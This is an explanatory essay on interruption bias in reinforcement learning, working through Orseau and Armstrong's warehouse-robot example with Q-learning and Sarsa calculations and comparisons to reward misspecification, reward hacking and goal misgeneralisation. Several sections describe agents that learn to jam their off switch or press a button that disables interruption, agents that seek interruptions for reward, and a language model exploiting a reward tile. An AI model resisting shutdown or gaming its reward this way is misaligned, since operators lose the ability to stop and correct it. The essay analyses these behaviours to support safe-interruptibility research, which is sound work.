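# How human interruptions bias what a reinforcement-learning agent learns

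## The warehouse robot and how interruptions change what it learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a numerical reward after each action, and the agent adjusts its behaviour until it collects about as much reward as the task allows. Engineers have used the method to control robots, manage energy storage and play backgammon and Go.

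People often supervise an agent while it is still learning, and sometimes they step in. An operator might stop a robot that is about to break something, lift it out of a corner, or use it for an hour on a job outside its training. An *intervention* is any act by a person or supervising program that changes what an agent does or experiences while it runs. An *interruption* is an intervention that temporarily stops the agent or replaces its behaviour.

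An agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. If they interrupt one kind of work more often than another, that work earns less reward, and the agent gradually learns to do less of it. This can happen even when the reward function is correct and nobody meant to discourage the work.

Most of this analysis uses an example from *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau, then at the AI company Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. The boxes outside matter more, so the designer sets a reward of 1 for carrying a box in, 0.6 for sorting one, and 0 for the walk out. The *intended task* is the task as the designer specified it, without interruptions.

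It rains half the time in this country, so on half of the robot's trips a person has to hurry out, shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot earns 0 for a trip that ends this way. Orseau and Armstrong draw the designer's task in black arrows and the shutdown as a red arrow. The task with the red arrow included is the *interrupted task*, which is the task as the agent experiences it. In the interrupted task, the robot has more reason to stay indoors and sort.

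### The basic terms

A *state* is the situation the agent is in. The robot has two states, Inside and Outside. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Inside, the robot can sort or go out. Outside, it can only pick up a box and carry it in. After each action, the agent receives a number called a *reward* and enters the next state, which may be the same as the last. If the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, the setup is called a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The same action can have different outcomes. For example, carrying a box in can lead to a reward of 1 half the time, and to a shutdown and a reward of 0 the other half.

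Everything outside the agent's control is called the *environment*, and that includes human interruptions. The robot's record of a rainy trip contains a state, an action, a reward of 0 and a new state, but not the cause of the outcome. The entry would be the same whether a person shut the robot down or a gust of wind blew the box away, so a learning algorithm that works from these entries treats both as facts about what happens when the robot tries to carry boxes.

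A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, but *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard result that some policy with one fixed action per state does at least as well as any other, whatever state the agent begins in. The robot has a choice only in the state Inside, so we need to compare just two policies, "always sort" and "always go out and carry".

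To compare them we need a way of adding up reward over time. The *discount factor*, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives now, as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and as about 0.35 if it arrives ten steps later. The discounted total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. A steady reward of r at every step adds up to r / (1 − γ), which at γ = 0.9 is ten times r.

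The *action value*, or Q-value, is the discounted reward the agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. If the robot had correct action values for the best policy, it could choose well without planning, by taking the available action with the highest value. In the methods discussed here, learning mostly means making these values accurate.

### One choice between two jobs

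A much simpler version of the example shows the effect most quickly. The robot chooses once between sorting, for a reward of 0.6, and a single outdoor trip, for a reward of 1. This version treats the trip as one unit of work, however many movements it takes.

Let p be the chance that somebody interrupts a trip. The expected reward for a trip is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.

A trip is worth 1 − p, and sorting is worth 0.6. With no rain, p is 0, so a trip is worth 1. With Orseau and Armstrong's rain, p is one half, so a trip is worth 0.5, less than sorting. Sorting is worth more than a trip whenever p exceeds 0.4.

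Nobody tells the robot what p is. It keeps an estimate of what a trip pays and, after each trip, moves the estimate some fraction of the way toward the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate).

The fraction α is the *learning rate*. Suppose α is 0.1 and a long dry spell has raised the estimate for trips to 1. One interrupted trip lowers it to 0.9, the next to 0.81, and five in a row lower it to 0.59, just under the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that always takes the job with the higher estimate then stays indoors, where it gathers no further evidence about trips. Learning agents therefore also need some *exploration*, meaning that they occasionally take an action that does not look best.

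Five interruptions in a row happen by chance, and their effect on the robot's estimate fades with experience, but the bias caused by the rain remains. If the robot keeps trying both jobs, and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace so that single results matter less and less, its estimate for a trip settles at 1 − p, which here is 0.5. More experience makes the estimate steadier but doesn't bring it any closer to the 1 that the designer had in mind.

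### The same robot, step by step

The rewards in Orseau and Armstrong's drawing have a flaw that the one-choice version hides because it ignores time. Each arrow in an MDP normally takes one step, so a trip takes two steps, one to go out for a reward of 0 and one to carry a box in for a reward of 1. The outdoor loop therefore earns 0.5 a step even in dry weather, while sorting earns 0.6. The robot should sort from the start, so it has no preference for going outside that the rain could change.

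Discounting does not help, because the reward of 1 arrives a step late. A robot that goes back and forth forever collects the same discounted total as one that receives γ / (1 + γ) at every step, which is below 0.5 for every discount factor γ under 1. So the printed numbers are inconsistent with the story for any such γ.

This matters little for the paper, because the drawing is only an illustration, it doesn't specify a discount factor or how long each job takes, and the later proofs use a different MDP with its own numbers. The printed numbers work if a whole trip takes as long as one round of sorting, and the example then reduces to the one-choice version. But anyone who wants to run the example, or to see how a learning algorithm handles it, needs numbers that work when each arrow is a step.

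The smallest fix is to lower the reward for sorting to 0.4 and use a discount factor of 0.9, which gives the stepwise version. Raising the reward for a box would also work, but Orseau and Armstrong's general framework keeps all rewards between 0 and 1.

Take dry weather first. Write V for the discounted total, counted from Inside, of always going out and carrying. The robot earns 0 for going out. One step later it earns 1, and a step after that it is Inside again with the same prospects as before, so

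V = 0 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.9V),

which gives V = 0.9 / 0.19, or 4.74. Always sorting is worth 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.00. Carrying wins, as the designer intended.

Now suppose a person interrupts a fraction p of the trips, and each shutdown takes one step, gives a reward of 0 and leaves the robot Inside. The expected reward on the second step falls from 1 to 1 − p and nothing else in the equation changes, so the value of always carrying becomes 4.74 × (1 − p). At p = 1/2 that is 2.37, compared with 4.00 for sorting. Sorting has the higher value once p exceeds about 0.16.

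That threshold is much lower than the 0.4 of the one-choice version because carrying's lead over sorting is a smaller share of carrying's value. An interruption chance of p removes a fraction p of that value, so the order of the jobs reverses once p exceeds the lead's share. The lead is 0.4 out of 1 in the one-choice version and 0.74 out of 4.74 in the stepwise version. Two jobs that the designer values almost equally can therefore switch order even when interruptions are rare.

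Longer shutdowns lower the threshold further. If the robot stays off for ten steps instead of one, each time it is interrupted it loses the box and nine more steps in which it could have been working. Repeating the calculation with that delay gives a threshold of about 0.05, or one trip in twenty. An operator who rarely interrupts but leaves the robot off for a long time can change what it learns as much as one who interrupts often and briefly.

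With γ = 0.9 and rain on half the trips, any sorting reward between about 0.24 and 0.47 produces the same reversal as 0.4. But if the discount factor γ is below two-thirds, a robot that earns 0.4 for sorting would sort in any weather, because the later reward for a box is discounted too heavily.

The figures of 4.74, 4.00 and 2.37 are the values of whole policies, each followed forever. The values of single actions are closer together. In the intended task, a robot that sorts once and then goes back to carrying has an expected return of 0.4 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.66, only slightly less than the 4.74 from going out at once, because one round of sorting only postpones the trips. In the interrupted task, the best policy is to sort, so a robot that goes out once and then sorts has an expected return of 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 4.00) = 3.69, compared with 4.00 for always sorting.

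| Counted from Inside | Intended task | Interrupted task (p = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 4.74 | 2.37 |
| Always sort | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Go out once, then follow the best policy | 4.74 | 3.69 |
| Sort once, then follow the best policy | 4.66 | 4.00 |

The last two rows hold the action values for the best policy in each task.

### Interruption bias

*Interruption bias* is the difference between what an agent learns with interruptions and what it would have learned from the same task without them. In the stepwise version, the table shows that interruptions lower the action value of going out by about 1.05 and that of sorting by 0.66. Sorting loses value even though nobody interrupts the robot while it sorts, because the value of a round of sorting includes whatever the robot does afterwards, and in the intended task it would have gone on to carry boxes.

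The values can be biased without changing the robot's behaviour. If people interrupted only one trip in ten, always carrying would be worth 4.26, which is 0.47 less than in dry weather but still more than 4.00. The robot would undervalue its outdoor work but keep doing it. Someone who watched only the robot's behaviour would see nothing wrong until the interruption rate passed the threshold, when the robot would stop going outside altogether.

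"Bias" here means a departure from the intended task, but the word is open to objection because the robot's estimates are accurate for the world it has met. If half of all trips will always end in a shutdown, sorting does collect more reward by the designer's own figures, and it is hard to identify a mistake in what the robot has learned. Orseau and Armstrong answer that the interruptions look like "part of the task" from the agent's position but should count as external to it. Their answer is convincing if the interruptions belong to a period of supervision, or if the designer expects to stop needing them, for example by giving the robot a rain cover. It is much less convincing if the interruptions are a permanent condition of the work. The example doesn't specify which situation applies, so the calculation shows that the robot's preference changes, but whether that change is a fault depends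 on what the designer wants from the robot.

The bias also arises only if the agent is learning while people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong point out that a designer could train an agent without interruptions, fix its policy, and only then interrupt it. The interruptions would reduce its reward but could not change what it had learned. The problem is therefore limited to agents that keep learning as their surroundings change, which are also the agents people have most reason to monitor.

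So far the robot can avoid a shutdown only by staying indoors, which is fairly harmless. Suppose that in the one-choice version it can also jam its own off switch before going out, and that the lost time lowers its reward by 0.1. A trip with the switch jammed is then worth 0.9. In the intended task no robot would learn to do this, since an ordinary trip is worth 1. In the interrupted task an ordinary trip is worth 0.5 and sorting is worth 0.6, so jamming the switch is the robot's best option. With rain on half the trips, it remains the best option as long as jamming lowers the reward by less than 0.4. The reward function contains nothing about switches, but this robot learns to resist its operator because of the same zero rewards that kept the first robot indoors. Orseau and Armstrong warn of this kind of outcome, in which an agent learns to disable the red button.

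An agent can also learn to seek interruptions, if they bring more reward than the work they replace. Suppose the designer had ranked the jobs in the opposite order, with a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 0.5 for each box from outside, so that the robot should stay in. Suppose also that the person who fetches it out of the rain brings two boxes along to save a walk, and the sensor at the door credits both to the robot. A shutdown then earns the robot 1. With rain on half the trips, the expected reward for a trip is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the robot learns to go outside. It would learn this whenever the chance of interruption exceeded 0.2. If the robot could see the sky, it would learn to go out only when it rained.

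For this reason Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that does not learn to prevent "(or seek!)" interruptions. An agent has this property, which they call *safe interruptibility*, if, however often people interrupt it, it comes to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Armstrong's proposal a year earlier, to compensate the agent for what it loses when interrupted, had a similar aim.

### Two update rules

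In the one-choice version, the robot could wait for the result of a trip and then correct its estimate. In the stepwise version, the result is an endless stream of rewards, so the robot can't wait for all of it. Q-learning and Sarsa, two of the oldest and simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, instead add the latest reward after each step to the agent's own discounted estimate of future rewards, and treat the sum as the result.

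Both keep a table of estimates, with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ (read "s prime"). The algorithm then changes the entry for s and a, with α as the learning rate and γ as the discount factor:

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| In symbols | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)] | Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)] |
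| In words | Move the old estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the *best* action in the new state. | Move the old estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimate for the action the agent *actually takes* in the new state. |
| Meaning of a′ | Each action open to the agent in s′; the rule uses the one with the highest estimate. | The agent's next action, whatever it is. |

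The arrow means "becomes". The rules in the two columns differ only in which next action they count in the last term in the brackets. Sarsa is named after the five things it needs for one update: state, action, reward, state, action.

The difference also affects the order of steps in the two algorithms, as McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) presents them. A Sarsa agent has to choose its next action before it can update the table, whereas a Q-learning agent updates the table first and then chooses, because its rule needs only the highest entry for the new state.

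An agent's next action is usually the one with the highest estimate, and then the two rules make the same change. The changes differ when the agent takes another action, as it sometimes must to explore. In a common scheme, *ε-greedy* action selection, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

Here is one update from early in training, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The robot's table lists a value of 4.5 for carrying a box in from Outside. For Inside, it lists 4 for going out and 3 for sorting. The robot carries a box in on a dry day, receives a reward of 1 and is now Inside. Its next action, chosen at random, is to sort.

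Q-learning uses the higher of the two entries for Inside, the 4 for going back outside, even though the robot is about to sort. Its result for the step is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, which raises the entry for carrying from 4.5 to 4.51. Sarsa uses the entry for sorting, so its result is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, which lowers the entry for carrying from 4.5 to 4.42. If the robot had gone straight back outside, Sarsa would also have used the 4, and the entry for carrying would now be 4.51 in both tables.

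## How this bias differs from a misspecified reward

Interruptions can lead the warehouse robot to avoid outdoor work even though nobody has edited its reward function. A mistake in the reward function could produce the same behavior, with the robot sorting boxes all day when its designer wanted it to carry them in. But correcting a wrong reward requires a different repair from correcting a biased sample of experience.

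### What changes and what stays the same

The warehouse robot's reward function gives the same rewards whatever the weather. A robot that somebody has carried indoors has not brought in a box, so 0 is the correct reward. The rain affects a different part of the MDP, the *transition probabilities*, the chances of each outcome after each action. Without interruptions, every attempt to carry a box in ends with the box inside, but with rain on half the trips, only half of them do.

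The policy that earns the most depends on both the rewards and the transition probabilities, so it can change when only the probabilities do. In the stepwise version, the rain reversed the ranking of carrying and sorting in this way, without changing the reward function.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct. In practice, a designer could check this by letting the robot learn again without interruptions, which would remove interruption bias but not a mistake in the reward function.

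### Four related failures

A reward function is *misspecified* when it does not rank behaviours as the designer intended. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe three ways this can happen: the designer can give the right considerations the wrong weights, measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing in too few places. In one of their traffic simulations, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward was for average speed. Small neural networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

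The warehouse robot's reward function passes this test because, in the intended task, it ranks carrying above sorting, as the designer does. The car on the ramp would stay there even if nobody interrupted it.

Recent papers use the term in much the same way, though often for rewards that a program has learned from people's judgments. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models such a reward as a mixture of what people really find acceptable and some irrelevant feature that their recorded preferences happened to favour. The error is still in the values assigned to outcomes, and the warehouse example has no such error.

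*Reward hacking* is what can follow when an agent optimises a flawed reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when it is possible. Let J₁(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The pair is *hackable* in a given environment if there are two policies π and π′ such that

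J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one example of a misspecified reward, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot gets a reward of 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

In the warehouse, the written reward and the true reward are the same function, so they can't disagree about any pair of policies. The ranking of two policies still reverses when we keep that function and compare an environment with interruptions to one without. This reversal has the same form as the one Skalse and colleagues study, but they vary the reward and hold the environment fixed.

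The term "reward hacking" is now used more loosely. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, apply it to AI systems that exploit misspecified objectives to score highly without meeting the intended goal. When they gave language models a small grid in which the agent should travel round a track, GPT-5-mini repeatedly collected the reward from a single arrow tile by stepping on and off it. The warehouse robot avoids outdoor work because that work really does earn it less, not because it has found a loophole of this kind.

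*Reward tampering* is interference with the process that produces the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) covers tampering with both the reward function and the information that reaches it. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to send itself an update that always gives it the maximum reward.

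A robot that stays in and sorts has not tampered with its reward process. Neither has the robot that jams its off switch, because the switch plays no part in calculating the reward. A delivered box still earns a reward of 1, and jamming only makes a delivery more likely. Jamming would be tampering if operators shut the robot down to install a corrected reward function, since Everitt and colleagues count preventing such an update as tampering. The robot that goes out so that somebody will fetch it, along with two boxes, is a mixed case. The interruption gives it the opportunity, but the reward is also faulty, because the door sensor credits the robot with boxes it didn't carry.

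*Goal misgeneralisation* is the closest problem to interruption bias, because the reward can be correct in both. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* for a learned model that behaves as if it were pursuing an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training. In one of their examples, an agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the expert was replaced with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new bot, despite repeated penalties. Following the bot and visiting the spheres in the right order had earned the same reward in training, so training could not distinguish between them.

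Training does distinguish between the warehouse robot's two jobs, because carrying earns less reward than sorting whenever people interrupt enough trips, and the robot learns this correctly. Its unwanted behavior also appears during training, whereas the agent with the spheres went wrong only after its surroundings changed.

The remedies differ for the same reason. Shah and colleagues trained another agent only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and it kept gathering shields after the monsters had gone. Training on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem. But more varied experience helps the warehouse robot only if it lowers the share of trips that people interrupt.

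Someone could train the robot in the rain, freeze its policy and move it to a dry country, where it would go on sorting. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, and an observer who saw only the dry warehouse could not tell the difference. The labels are also unsettled. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation, while Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. It is safer to ask which part of the problem is wrong: the reward, the process that delivers it, what the agent learned from good training, or the experience it had.

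### When an interruption works like a pay cut

Suppose that nobody ever interrupts the robot, but the designer pays 0.5 for a box by mistake. In the one-choice version a trip is worth 0.5 and sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot sorts, just as it does in the rain. The same holds in the stepwise version, where the value of always carrying is

V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9V) = 2.37.

This equation is the same whether the 0.5 is a certain reward or the average of 1 and 0, so every value in the interrupted task is also the same. In general, interrupting a fraction p of the trips has the same effect as multiplying the reward for a box by 1 − p.

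Skalse and colleagues use the step behind this equivalence as a notational convenience. In a fixed environment, they average the reward over an action's possible outcomes and write it as a function of the state and action alone. For carrying a box, that average is 1 in dry weather and 0.5 when it rains on half the trips. Anyone who saw only the averages would conclude that the designer had changed the reward. The robot's log would contain a mix of ones and zeros, while the log of a robot whose reward had been reduced to 0.5 would contain 0.5 for every trip, but an algorithm that learns expected values would learn the same values in both cases.

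The behaviour of the robot given too little reward even meets a formal definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. The proxy, or stand-in reward, must correlate with the true reward while the agent follows the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces less true reward than the base policy did.

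Suppose the base policy is a robot that tosses a coin to choose between its jobs each time it is Inside, and that the proxy reward for a box is 0.5 while the true reward is 1. In the stepwise version, the two reward functions have a correlation of about 0.9. The coin-tossing robot earns 4.48 in true reward, while a robot that optimises the proxy always sorts and earns 4.00. So the robot that optimises the proxy counts as hacking its reward. The interrupted robot behaves identically, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching them, but it does not count as hacking because its reward function contains no error.

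Engineers can also use the link deliberately. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an agent in one environment for use in another with different transition probabilities, and changes the reward to compensate for the difference. The paper proves that, under a mild assumption, this method yields a nearly optimal policy for the second environment. The main limitation is that the training environment must be random enough.

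### Where the comparison fails

The reduced reward matches the interruptions because the shutdown in the stepwise version meets three conditions. It takes one step, it leaves the robot Inside, where a delivery would also have left it, and it is equally likely whatever the robot does. Without these conditions, a single wrong reward no longer reproduces the interrupted task.

Suppose each shutdown lasts ten steps, still with rain on half the trips. Always carrying then has a value of 1.03, which an uninterrupted robot would get if the reward for a box were 0.22. But going out once and sorting from then on has a value of 2.70, and an uninterrupted robot would get that only if the reward for a box were −0.60. No single reward for a box gives both values, because a long shutdown takes away time as well as a box, and that time is worth more to a robot that would have spent it sorting than to one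 that would have gone straight back into the rain. The same problem arises if people leave the robot somewhere else, such as a repair bay, where its expected future reward is different.

A more serious failure occurs when the robot's behaviour affects its chance of being interrupted. In the one-choice version, the interrupted robot gained by jamming its off switch, even with a penalty of 0.1 for doing so. For a robot that is never interrupted but receives too little reward, jamming the switch would only lower the value of a trip from 0.5 to 0.4. Both robots make the same choice between sorting and carrying, but only the interrupted one has a reason to disable its switch. Treating interruption bias as a simple reduction in reward therefore hides the behaviour that most worries Orseau and Armstrong.

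The robot might also avoid interruptions harmlessly. If it could see the sky, it would go out on dry days and sort on wet ones. To reproduce this behavior with a wrong reward, the designer would have to set the reward for a box to 1 in dry weather and 0 in the rain.

Interruptions can also become rarer as the robot improves. If people stopped half of a beginner's trips but only a tenth of an expert's, the equivalent reward for a box would rise from 0.5 to 0.9 with practice, so no fixed reward would have the same effect as the interruptions. Once people stopped fewer than 40% of its trips, the robot would prefer to go out. But it may never improve that much, because it prefers to sort at first and so gets little practice outdoors.

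### Raising the reward for a box

If the rain halves the value of a trip, doubling the reward for a box restores it, as long as it rains on half the trips. A trip is then worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot goes outside again.

The problem appears when we add a third job, unloading a lorry of frozen food that sometimes arrives. This job is worth 1.5 to the designer, and nobody ever interrupts it.

| Reward for a box and weather | Sorting | Outdoor trip | Unloading frozen food |
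|---|---|---|---|
| 1, always dry | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1, rain on half the trips | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, rain on half the trips | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2, always dry | 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 |

With the raised reward and no rain, the robot fetches ordinary boxes while the frozen food thaws. The same happens with any third job worth between 1 and 2. To fix a problem caused by interruptions, the designer has written a reward function that is itself misspecified for the intended task.

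The designer could also raise the reward for the frozen food, but the correct factor for outdoor work is 1 / (1 − p), which changes with the weather. If it rained on three trips in four, a reward of 2 would make a trip worth 0.5 and the robot would go back to sorting. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) raises a similar concern that a reward designed for a self-driving car with clear weather in mind may not work in new conditions. The reward needed also depends on the length of the shutdown. In the stepwise version with ten-step shutdowns, a box would need a reward of almost 3.9 before carrying beat sorting.

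Doubling the reward also strengthens the robot's motive to prevent interruptions. With a reward of 1 and no lorry to unload, jamming the switch was the best option if it reduced the robot's reward by less than 0.4. With a reward of 2, a jammed trip is worth 2 minus that reduction and an ordinary trip is worth 1, so jamming is best if the reduction is less than 1. The robot now goes outside as the designer wished, but it loses twice as much reward in each shutdown. Armstrong proposed a compensatory reward given only when an interruption happens, which would at least leave the dry-weather reward for a box at 1.

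### Whether the designer left something out

A critic might say that the reward function was wrong from the start. It rains in this country, and a person who has to run out and fetch a robot loses time and gets wet. If the designer cares about that, the reward should include it. Suppose each rescue subtracts a fifth of the reward for a box. A trip is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. On this view, the robot is right to sort, because sorting avoids a harm that the designer left out of the reward.

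*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a well-known set of test environments, lends the objection some support. Each environment has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which measures what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call problems where the two differ specification problems, and they class safe interruptibility as one. In their off-switch environment, a robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at its goal. The direct route crosses a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the robot for the rest of the episode. A detour crosses a button that disables the interruption.

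*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that, in the same layout, the direct route scores 42 points if nothing interrupts the robot, and the detour scores 38. With Leike and colleagues' limit of 100 steps, an interrupted episode scores about −100. The direct route therefore averages about −29, so a robot that maximises the visible reward presses the button.

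Yet the 2026 paper classifies this environment the opposite way, treating the visible and hidden rewards as always equal and safety as purely a matter of behaviour. Both descriptions are defensible. Leike and colleagues' performance function gives the same values to the same events as the visible reward, but it counts only episodes without an interruption. Whether that makes the reward misspecified depends on whether a rule about which episodes to count belongs in a reward function. Leike and colleagues say a core part of the problem is the difference between the data the agent sees and the data it would have seen without interruptions, which fits interruption bias better than a mistaken reward.

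A good hidden score doesn't necessarily mean that a model accepts being interrupted. When Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in this environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on the hidden measure, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption cell for an object to collect and walked straight into it. The models had no training on the task, so the result provides little evidence about bias from interruptions.

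Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, offer a definition that favours the critic more. They call a reward misspecified if it would produce the expected behaviour in the world the designer imagines, but some optimal policy in the agent's actual world would not meet those expectations. In their example, a supervisor confuses two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor leads the agent to the wrong state, so no single reward function works in both the imagined world and the actual one. If the warehouse designer had imagined a country without rain, the reward of 1 for a box would be misspecified in this sense.

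But Orseau and Armstrong's designer knows about the rain and the interruptions, and wants the robot to learn what it would have learned without being interrupted. Adding the rain and the human effort to the reward would not achieve this. A penalty for each rescue would make the robot more inclined to stay indoors, and a higher reward for boxes would distort its choices in dry weather. The designer's wish concerns which experience the robot should learn from, and rewards for outcomes are a poor way to express that. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) takes a compatible view, treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the world the designer wrote it for. If that world is a warehouse without interruptions, rewards of 1 and 0.6 mean that the robot should carry boxes.

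Orseau and Armstrong do not apply this reply to every interruption. If operators stop a robot at two o'clock every night, they want it to bring its work to a convenient point beforehand, which it can do only if it treats the stop as part of the task. An operator may also stop a robot for doing something harmful that the reward function fails to penalise, and that interruption is evidence that the reward is wrong. The rain example is also debatable, since a designer whose robot could see the sky might well prefer it to sort on wet days.

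## Treating the interruption as the agent's own action

When a person carries the warehouse robot in from the rain, its log records that it tried to carry a box and earned nothing. Orseau and Armstrong propose that the operator instead send a signal that makes the robot's own program drive it back inside without a box. The log then records a different action, returning, with a reward of 0. Returning also earns 0 in dry weather, so the entry is correct for the intended task, and the robot's estimate for carrying boxes doesn't change.

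The interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy without changing the environment. Orseau and Armstrong say that this solves half the problem, because interruptions still bias some learning algorithms. They prove that Q-learning avoids this bias, and that Sarsa is biased but can be fixed with a small change.

### The interruption scheme

An *interruption scheme* consists of an initiation function, an interruption policy and a limit on how reliably the agent obeys.

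The *initiation function*, I, takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the situation calls for an interruption and 0 means it doesn't. It might return 1 when the robot's sensors detect the edge of a cliff, or when a signal arrives from an operator's remote control. The *interruption policy* determines what the agent does during an interruption. It could make a robot step back from the cliff or stop moving. In the warehouse, it makes the robot drive inside.

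The limit, written θ (theta), is a number between 0 and 1 that can change over time. At each step the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I, and its own policy otherwise. Write π for its own policy, ρ for the interruption policy and h for the history so far. The probability that the agent takes action a at time t is then

θₜ I(h) ρ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) π(a | h).

Suppose the robot is outside and its own policy would carry a box in. The signal has arrived, so I is 1, and θ is 0.9. The robot returns empty-handed with probability 0.9 and carries the box in anyway with probability 0.1.

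θ and I determine what the agent does once somebody has pressed the button, not how likely somebody is to press it, so Orseau and Armstrong count them as part of the agent. A designer can therefore choose θ without knowing how often it rains.

### The formal definition

To define safe interruptibility exactly, let an agent run with interruptions until time t, and call its history hₜ. From that point, work out two values, both on the assumption that the interruptions have stopped. V*(hₜ) is the value of the best possible policy, and V(hₜ) is the value of the agent's own policy π. The difference between them is what the agent would lose by having learned the wrong thing. Safe interruptibility requires that

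V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

This must hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy, under at least one schedule of θ that tends to 1. A weak version requires only that the average of the difference over time tend to 0. An agent that meets it can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

Without the condition that θ tends to 1, a designer could satisfy the definition by setting θ to 0, which disconnects the button. But if θ is 1 from the start, the agent always obeys and may never try some of the actions whose values it has to learn.

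### Why the highest earner avoids interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to show that an agent is not safely interruptible if it maximizes its reward given that people will interrupt it.

The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, *a* gives 1 and *b* gives 0. Interruptions happen only in state 2, where they force the agent to take *b* with probability θ.

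Without interruptions, the best policy is to always take *a*. This gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

Now let θ be at least 0.5. An agent that starts in state 1 and always chooses *a* earns 1 on its first step and at most 0.5, on average, on its second. Even if it earned the full 1 on every later step, its total would be no more than

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + (0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 1.75.

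An agent that stays in state 1 and always takes *b* earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The agent that maximises its reward under interruption therefore never enters state 2.

Nobody has to interrupt this agent, so an operator would see nothing that looked like resistance. But if the interruptions stopped, its policy would still have a value of 1.8 when it could have a value of 2. The loss of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent fails even the weak version of the definition. A different schedule doesn't help, because for any fixed θ, the same bound on always choosing *a* is 2 − θ/2. This falls below 1.8 once θ exceeds 0.4, and θ has to tend to 1.

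Safe interruptibility therefore lowers the agent's reward for as long as the interruptions continue. The loss is small in this example, at least 0.05 out of 1.8, but much larger in the warehouse.

### Q-learning and Sarsa in the warehouse

To apply the scheme to the stepwise version, we give the robot a second action, *Return*, in the state Outside. *Return* takes one step, earns 0 and leads Inside. The operator signals on half the robot's visits to Outside, and θ is close enough to 1 that we can treat the robot as always obeying. We also assume the robot cannot see the signal, so Outside is still a single state.

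The robot's earnings are the same as when somebody carried it in, since half its trips still end without a box. The two algorithms nevertheless end up with different tables:

| Action value | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, go out | 4.74 | 3.69 |
| Inside, sort | 4.66 | 4.00 |
| Outside, carry | 5.26 | 4.60 |
| Outside, return | 4.26 | 3.60 |

Q-learning sends the robot out, as the designer intended. Carrying a box now earns 1 every time, so its value is 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26. When the algorithm updates the entry for going out, it uses the highest entry for Outside, which is 5.26 whether the robot then carries a box or returns without one. The value of going out is therefore 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74, the same as in the intended task.

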